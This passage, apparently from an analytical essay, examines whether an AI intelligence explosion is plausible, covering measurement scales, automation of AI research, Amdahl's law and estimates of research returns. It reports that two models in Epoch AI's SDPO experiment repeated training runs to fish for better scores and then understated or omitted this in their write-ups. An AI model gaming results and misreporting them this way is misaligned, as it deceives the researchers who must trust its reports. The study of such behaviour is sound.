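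The pattern may also be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, the component's share fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released after September 2024, when companies introduced models that reason step by step before answering. Krakauer suggests that the ability to search deeply for a solution and the ability to recall a wide range of facts are becoming less closely linked. But the evidence is weak at best, because the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four.

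Even a perfect correlation between abilities would not show that intelligence can keep growing. Correlations measure how abilities vary together, and they would be the same whether the best model was slightly ahead of the worst or a thousand times ahead. They can help address the worry that one ability might grow explosively while the others lag.

### More speed or more intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) asked what it would mean for intelligence to explode. Chalmers counted Hutter among the four of his own commentators who wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity. Hutter imagined a society of software minds in a simulated world and considered what would happen as its computers improved.

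If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their world equally, the only change the inhabitants can notice is that the outside world, if they can see it, seems to slow down. People outside see the simulated society speed up until they can no longer follow it. Eventually it may look like random noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. This is an explosion of speed, but nobody inside or outside has experienced an explosion of intelligence.

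If the extra computing power goes into creating more minds, each remains as intelligent as before. Their society may produce more inventions a year, and an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear evidence that larger groups make more intelligent decisions. If the power speeds up one mind but not its surroundings, that mind has more time to think between observations and should make better decisions, though limited information may still restrict what it can do. Without extra computing power, Hutter considered an intelligence explosion implausible even if the algorithms improved. He gave little argument for this, and Forethought's more recent estimates suggest that a software intelligence explosion is plausible.

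For the people outside, however, speed alone could cause trouble. A mind no more intelligent than a human's but 1,000 times faster would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes Walsh's fast-thinking dog among the arguments against a singularity, but also warns that a large difference in speed would make an AGI very hard for humans to control.

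Hutter then asked whether intelligence has a maximum. He and Shane Legg had earlier defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. The score is always between 0 and 1, so intelligence measured this way cannot grow without limit. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run.

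Games give a simpler illustration. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy, and no amount of extra intelligence can improve on it. Chess also has one, but finding it would take far too much computation, so programs can only get closer to it. In Hutter's example, let I be a program's chess intelligence, with 1 for perfect play, and suppose that I rises steadily from 0 to 1, with no explosion. If we instead measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I), the same program scores 10 when I is 0.9 and 1,000 when I is 0.999, and its score goes to infinity as play becomes perfect. The new measure has a mathematical singularity, although the program is only slightly better at the end than it was just before.

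An upper limit on measured intelligence would not necessarily limit its consequences. Hutter pointed out that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which survives or holds power, much as a split second can decide a race. He also saw no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale, though he could not rule it out.

### One record of progress on several scales

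*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a further problem. Even if everyone agreed on what intelligence is and could rank all AI systems by it, they would still have to choose how to assign numbers to the systems, and that choice can change the shape of the growth curve.

Chess players have *Elo ratings*, which estimate strength from the results of games. Behind them is a simpler measure, in which the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program gains 400 points a year while its opponent stays the same. Leaving out draws, its progress looks like this:

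| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same games, but the Elo lead grows linearly, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and the share of games won levels off just below 100 percent. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and Ord considers it unclear whether to call their progress linear or exponential.

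A quantity that goes to infinity by a certain date also does so on a logarithmic scale. In the hyperbolic example A = 1/(1 − t), A has grown tenfold by t = 0.9, a hundredfold by 0.99 and a thousandfold by 0.999. The number of tenfold increases at those times is 1, 2 and 3, and it also passes every finite number before t = 1. Ord calls two measures *similar* if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Switching between similar measures can change whether growth is linear or exponential, but not whether there is a mathematical singularity.

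Other measures have no upper limit. Engineers often use the *mean time between failures*, which is how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. A system that makes one mistake in 100 tasks is 99 percent reliable and averages 100 tasks per mistake. At one mistake in 1,000 tasks, it is 99.9 percent reliable and averages 1,000. A system that never makes a mistake has an infinite time between failures but a reliability of only 100 percent. When measured in tasks instead of hours, the mean time between failures is given by Hutter's formula, with reliability in place of I.

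Ord borrows the term *coordinate singularity* from physics for such cases. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates they were using rather than the black hole itself. An infinite time between failures is also a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when one measures reliability instead.

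One of the most widely used measures of AI progress is the *time horizon*, tracked by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes half the time. Ord observes that it behaves somewhat like a time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of the kind in METR's benchmark perfectly, however long they were. It could still lack creativity or be slow to learn from new experience, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A rapidly rising time horizon is evidence of progress on the benchmark's kind of task, but even an infinite one would not show that superintelligence had arrived.

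### The argument from transistors

Thorstad's argument from hardware depends heavily on the choice of scale. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, Thorstad argues, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which many people will find implausible. He infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil.

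Kelly made the same complaint in 2017, writing that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but its performance was not. The futurist Ray Kurzweil told him that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so levels arrive at a steady rate. Kelly took this as a concession that intelligence is not exploding.

For chess and Go, however, the gains are linear because Thompson and his colleagues measured them in Elo, and the same results are exponential if measured as the odds of winning. A gain of about 120 Elo points doubles the odds, so if each doubling of computing power added 120 points, the odds would rise in proportion to computing power. If it added only 60, the odds would rise with the square root of computing power, and a hundredfold increase in computing power would raise the odds tenfold. Even then, exponential growth in computing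 power would produce exponential growth in the odds.

Thorstad says that exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware to grow faster than exponentially. This is false for chess and Go if performance is measured by the odds of winning. He also challenges defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and the odds of winning are such a measure, at least for these two games. The same may not be true for weather or proteins, where researchers score performance in other ways.

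The figure of 33 million also shows less than it seems to, because the size of the rise depends on how intelligence is scored. The transistor count doubled about 25 times. Scoring intelligence in proportion to transistors gives a 33-million-fold rise, while adding one point for each doubling gives a rise of 25 points. The same change sounds absurd on the first scale and modest on the second. There is no fact about how many times more intelligent the computers have become until someone specifies the scale.

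Thorstad also makes a harder demand, that defenders who choose a generous scale explain why an increase on it would bring extraordinary powers. On the odds scale, a thousandfold rise in chess ability is only 1,200 Elo points. If a measure of general intelligence had already risen 33-million-fold without a singularity, there would be little reason to expect one from another thousandfold rise. A thousandfold rise on a stricter scale would be more impressive but much harder to achieve. Defenders must use the same scale to show both that growth is fast and that its results would be enormous.

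### Arguments that do without general intelligence

Chalmers admits that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of it, such as its logarithm. He therefore accepts only measures that fit people's intuitions well enough for the conclusion to mean what it appears to mean. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that it would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still matter.

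His version of the argument that starts from a single ability, such as programming, instead of general intelligence answers Kelly's objection directly. The link between that ability and the ones people care about can be indirect. For example, skill at design may have little to do with being happy but somewhat more to do with the ability to create happy systems. The link has to hold for only one type of AI system, not for every possible mind.

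In exchange, Chalmers has to show separately that each ability would rise with programming ability. Krakauer's data give a reason for caution, since scores on a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge had almost no correlation (0.04) among the models with scores on both, though the sample was small. This version also keeps the problem of scale, because it still requires proportionate gains, which are undefined until someone decides what programming twice as well means.

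Economists avoid that problem by measuring efficiency. Ord describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which A stands for how efficiently AI uses computing power. If better software doubles A, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so "twice as much" has a definite meaning. The measure is also directly connected to the speed of research.

However, this is no longer a model of intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because the AI workforce grows while each worker stays at about the human level. This is close to Hutter's case of a society that adds more minds. It leaves open whether a vast number of human-level researchers could build something far more intelligent than themselves. Ord suggests treating the model as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he doubts that even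 unlimited computing power would let current methods succeed in fields where no program can reliably check the answers. The model also starts from an AI that can already do research as well as a human.

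## Whether AI can carry out AI research without people

Whether AI can already do research as well as a human depends on the part of the research. To find a better way to train language models, for example, somebody has to decide that training methods are worth studying, think of a change that might help, and design an experiment to test it. Somebody then has to write the code, run the experiment on a cluster of chips, watch for failures, and decide whether the result is real and what to try next. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code and does much of the work of running experiments, while people still make most of the decisions about what to study, what to try, and whether the results are real.

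### Coding and running experiments

AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes the figure in its title from the company's securities filing, which also reported that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

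An engineer may still have specified, corrected and approved the code that Claude wrote, so these figures do not measure how much AI does alone. OpenAI has estimated that more directly for its own research tasks, and its estimates show that even coding, the most automated part of the job, is only partly automated. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's agents, working without human help, finished 23 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that by October they finished 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the software that runs a finished model for its users.

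OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, whereas the estimates that agents fail most tasks of four to eight hours are for agents working without help. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people at the company set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

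### Longer and longer tasks

METR's time horizons put many such results on one scale. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then has an AI system attempt the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. A simple curve of this kind is

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

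where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the system has an 80 percent chance of finishing a task of 6 hours 45 minutes. The 27 hours refer to human working time, and the AI may need much less.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than the doubling time of around seven months that METR (2026) gave for 2019 to 2025. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

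At the current pace, 27 hours would grow to 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, in roughly 19 months. Chan and colleagues mention similar tentative extrapolations, in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Checks support the trend more strongly than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in these human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such errors are possible because, as of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

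Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier progress was easier than it looked, but this does not imply a slowdown now, because the best systems passed the 30-minute mark long ago.

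A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside companies. For an 80 percent chance of success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The 80 percent standard probably exaggerates the gap, because if a fifth of the tasks people gave the agents were impossible, even a perfect system would only just reach 80 percent. But the gap is also large at 50 percent. Agents that finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks have a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, around a tenth of METR's longest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for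 its employees.

### Choosing questions and judging results

Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, list four conditions for AI to be close to improving itself without people. AI's code must keep getting better every few months, AI must move from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, engineers must hand over more work without losing quality, and researchers must rate AI's work above that of the best human coders. These are sensible signs to watch, but they mainly concern engineering, and a laboratory could meet all four while people still chose every research question.

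Developers have found it harder to train AI to make such choices. In coding and mathematics, a computer can check an answer and the model learns from whether it was right, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was good. METR has therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

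*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgement about research by giving them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. Guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent in about 95 of every 100 such tests, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored below it.

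Chan and colleagues cite more favourable results, in which AI in some situations predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work and which next step was worth taking. These findings may be compatible with the poor scores on *TASTE*. An idea for improving a benchmark score either works or fails when tried, so a model has outcomes to learn from. Whether a safety proposal is worth pursuing is a vaguer question, and experts disagree about it.

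### Whole research projects

Tests of separate skills may miss difficulties that arise when one system has to do everything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that met a lower standard. It came up with its own ideas, tested them and wrote up the results in a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

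*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's test of whether AI could make a discovery comparable to one that human researchers had recently made. That discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and cut them off from the internet. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one.

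Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it by a generous measure, but also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 percent. This small gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol could see. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, according to the longer report by Owen (2026), which the summary counts as no improvement.

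Both models also exaggerated their results. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up. A person would have to check all such work carefully, which would use up some of the time that automation saves.

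The models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and in another experiment the researchers gave Fable 5 its text, but none of these attempts matched the original result. This was a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. Still, these failures are strong evidence that AI could not reliably do the whole job in autumn 2026.

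### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic has tried to measure automation across all its research. Favaro and Wright's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from about 1 percent in March. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The method has two weaknesses. A model may overrate work done by a similar model, as Epoch AI's experience with exaggerated write-ups suggests. And when AI makes some kind of task easier, researchers do more of it, so AI's share of the total can rise while people still do all the hardest tasks. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolates the company's figures and gets AI leading the research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.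 The rise is steep enough to take this possibility seriously. But the remaining tasks will probably be the ones AI is worst at, and the trend on easier tasks gives little information about when AI will be able to do them.

### Why the last few percent matter

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a computation does little good if the rest stays slow. *Amdahl's law* also applies to research. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

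1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If 90 percent of the work in a 100-day project becomes instantaneous, 10 days remain, and the project runs 10 times faster. If 99 percent does, one day remains, and it runs 100 times faster.

| Share of the work automated | AI does it 10 times faster | AI does it 100 times faster | AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
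| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Making the AI faster speeds up research much more under full automation than under partial automation. At 90 percent automation, replacing an AI that works 100 times faster than people with one that works a million times faster raises the speed of research only from 9.2 to just under 10 times that of people working alone, because people still do the remaining 10 percent. At 100 percent, the same replacement makes research 10,000 times faster, as long as nothing else is in short supply. Only full automation lets each gain in the AI's speed accelerate work on the next AI by the same factor.

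A sudden singularity would require almost complete automation of AI research. To fit a year of research at today's pace into a week, AI would have to take over at least 98 percent of the work, and to fit it into a day, at least 99.7 percent.

Code output is already growing much faster than progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data from the company. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If coding had been half of all the work and had become 45 times faster while nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of 1.96 times. Coding's actual share of the work is unknown, but the calculation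 illustrates how a very large increase in code can lead to only a modest increase in progress.

A doubling is still more than some well-informed people had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. It is also more than Claude's 26 percent share could explain alone, since the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast even if that share took no time. AI presumably also helps with much of the work that people lead. But outsiders cannot properly check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

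Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but a laboratory could change it. If AI labour were cheap but its judgement poor, researchers could have it try a hundred ideas instead of picking the best one, provided they had enough compute for the experiments. This would allow a larger overall speedup than the law implies, although the need to check unreliable results would reduce it.

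*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI system from its *improver*, the mechanism that proposes changes to the system, evaluates them and selects which to keep. As in Walsh's example of machine learning, a system can keep getting better while its improver stays as people designed it, and that human work is easy to overlook. To do AI research without people, AI must be able to improve the improver too.

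### The case for superintelligence by 2030

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be able to carry out AI research without people soon, and expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything. He remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". He argues that AI could become superb at AI research while remaining poor at other work, because a computer can check many of the results, as in mathematics. AI systems with this narrow skill would then discover better learning methods, which would improve AI at everything. Patel expects them to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

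A reader who works with AI every day objected that he saw nothing of the kind in his job. Patel agrees that today's systems lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. But the objection doesn't address his argument, which requires AI to be good at AI research, not at the reader's job.

Cindy Wu raises a more damaging objection, arguing that most of the work in making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can raise without cheating. A measure that seemed sensible may stop being useful once a system learns to raise it in unintended ways. If people have to keep inventing and fixing these measures, AI is not doing the research alone.

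Patel answers that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which the first stage of training is designed to improve. Others could be how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argues that advances in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to work for generating images.

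The examples support Patel's claim that a narrow success can have general effects. They answer Wu less well, because people chose the measures and recognised which advances mattered. Epoch AI's test is also some evidence against Patel's view. The models had a clear numerical score to raise, which is the kind of research at which Patel expects AI to excel, but they made little progress and inflated the score by repeating runs. A checkable measure therefore does not guarantee success or honest results, though better models may do better.

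Wu also doubted that AI could supply the necessary training data. Patel describes a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can develop without expertise in other fields. If so, an AI that could replace those researchers could also improve the data. This is a good reply to Wu for the first stage of training, but it is less convincing for later stages, where models may need examples or feedback from experts in medicine or law.

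Even if Patel is right, the change he forecasts would be slower than a sudden singularity. Fitting the progress from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-6 in 2026 into one year, as he forecasts, means a speedup of about six times. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to take over at least 83 percent of the work, so people could still do up to about 17 percent of it.

### Whether AGI would be enough

AI research is cognitive work that people do, so if AGI can do roughly the full range of such work, it can do AI research almost by definition. But an AI that could do 99 percent of AI research would count as AGI for most purposes and still leave people as a bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Most well-educated adults could not do research at a leading AI laboratory, so a system could meet that definition without being able to do it either. Conversely,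 an AI could automate AI research before it is general, as Patel's argument shows.

The definition also doesn't include a price. Suppose a company can spend $1 billion a year on AI researchers. If each costs $10 million a year to run, the company gets 100 of them, probably fewer than the number of people it already employs. If each costs $10,000, it gets 100,000. The first AGI could therefore satisfy the second condition in principle and hardly affect the speed of research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. This suggests that the cost is not trivial, although one researcher may run many agents at once.

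A company that has trained one expert-level AI researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow, without having to educate or recruit each one. Chan and colleagues estimate that if such systems cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while leading companies employ thousands. But the copies might make the same mistakes or repeat one another's work, so a workforce a thousand times larger would not necessarily make progress a thousand times faster.

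## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

An automated research workforce would grow as AI software improved, because the same chips could run more copies of each automated researcher. But research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two gains that the field has already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Whether progress speeds up or dies away depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of research, and economists have a standard equation for comparing the two.

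### The threshold for acceleration

The equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ (delta) sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research divides among many workers. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, because they repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results.

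The remaining symbol, β (beta), describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A halves the growth rate when β = 1, and the growth rate stays constant when β = 0. If β is negative, ideas get easier to find as A grows.

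Suppose that people supply all the labour. For A to keep growing at a steady percentage rate, the workforce must grow just fast enough for the rise in L^λ to cancel the fall in A^(−β). This happens when λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of A, or

growth rate of A / growth rate of L = λ/β

This ratio, called the *returns to research effort* or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate it from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort, without measuring λ and β separately.

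Now suppose that AI takes over all the labour. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, then L = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β), where c = δk^λ

and the proportional growth rate becomes c A^(λ−β). This rises with A if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1. Each improvement then adds more to the workforce than it adds to the difficulty, and progress accelerates. If r = 1 the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

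In these terms, Bostrom's illustrative scenario has β = 0, which makes r infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for a different quantity.

### What different values of r imply

Let λ = 1 and let the first doubling of A take one year. Then β = 1/r, and each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
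|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14.5 years | 53.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 19 days | 3.4 years |

Any constant r above 1 leads to a mathematical singularity. If the doubling time starts at one year, infinitely many doublings would fit into 9.2 years at r = 1.2 and into 3.6 years at r = 1.9. Even at r = 1.9, the first thousandfold rise would take more than three years.

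The speed also depends on λ. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 6 percent less time than the one before if λ = 0.5, and 11 percent less if λ = 1. The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026), which in effect is an argument that λ is low. At λ = 0.5, a workforce a million times larger would make research only a thousand times faster. But a low λ would not by itself prevent an explosion, since β might be lower still.

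Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues expect to work against the feedback loop. The others are limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time no matter who carries them out, such as training runs. An estimate of r above 1 does not show that an explosion would happen, because one of the other frictions could still stop it.

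### Computer chips and the Intel objection

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth of chip density, took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. They found that research productivity had also declined in fields such as agriculture and drug development.

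The same figures imply a high value of r. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same four decades or so. Output therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. The true figure for labour is lower, because Bloom and his colleagues based their measure of effort on spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. The eighteenfold drop in research productivity shows that β is greater than zero, but it does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1.

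If r was so high for chips, why did the chip industry never explode? Naam's older essay, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, discusses the case of Intel. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran the software for designing the next generation. Although this was a feedback loop run by an organisation with far more brainpower than any one person, each doubling took roughly the same amount of time.

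Chan and colleagues answer this kind of objection without mentioning Naam. They accept that better chips have long powered better design tools, but say that in a software intelligence explosion the technology would do more of the work. As AI replaces people in more research tasks, each software advance would speed up a larger share of the process.

The equation supports their reply. Better processors helped Intel's engineers but did not replace them, so L depended mainly on how many people the industry hired. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the equation predicts the steady doublings that Naam describes, whatever the value of r. The Intel example is therefore weak evidence about a fully automated loop, but better evidence about one in which people still do essential work, as they do in AI research today.

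In a second argument in the same essay, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of the intelligence required. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a further 19 percent, and the gains would keep shrinking, together adding up to one doubling.

In the growth model, Naam's assumption means r = 0.5, because doubling the research effort yields only half a doubling of intelligence. But the model doesn't produce his ceiling. If r = 0.5 and λ = 1, then β = 2 and dA/dt is constant, so A rises at a steady rate without limit. Naam gets a ceiling because each AI in his example has the same amount of time and starts the design from scratch, whereas real researchers build on earlier work. He is right that there would be no takeoff at r = 0.5. But he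 chose the square law by analogy with approximate methods in computational chemistry, and estimates of r from AI research are higher.

### Estimates for AI software

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They measured research labour by counting the different authors who published in each area. Tadepalli compares their results with other published estimates, including one for computer vision by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

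| Area | Estimated by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Language models are the most relevant area, and their range is the only one in the table entirely above 1. In Ho and Whitfill's third area, the range runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which would allow anything from progress quickly dying out to explosive acceleration.

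The estimates may be too high because AI developers' computing power was growing rapidly during the years the estimates cover. Some gains that look like better software may have depended on bigger computers. The transformer, for example, improves performance greatly at large scales but only a little at small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attributed a 2,700-fold gain to changes whose benefit depends on scale and only a 2.6-fold gain to changes whose benefit does not.

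Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case of this problem. Let T be training compute and C the capability of AI, and suppose that

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is fixed at 100, better algorithms raise C until A also reaches 100 and C reaches 10,000. Beyond that point, even a millionfold improvement in algorithms adds nothing, because there aren't enough chips to use it. Real AI development is presumably less extreme, and today's stock of chips is already very large, so many scale-dependent improvements may still be available. But a software intelligence explosion takes place with a fixed stock of chips, so r could be lower than it was in the past.

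Other errors would make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training and improvements in the tools a model can use. They also count a better AI researcher only as a larger number of ordinary ones, although a single brilliant researcher may find something a thousand mediocre ones would miss. Counting authors could bias r in either direction, since somebody has to decide which neighbouring fields contributed to the progress.

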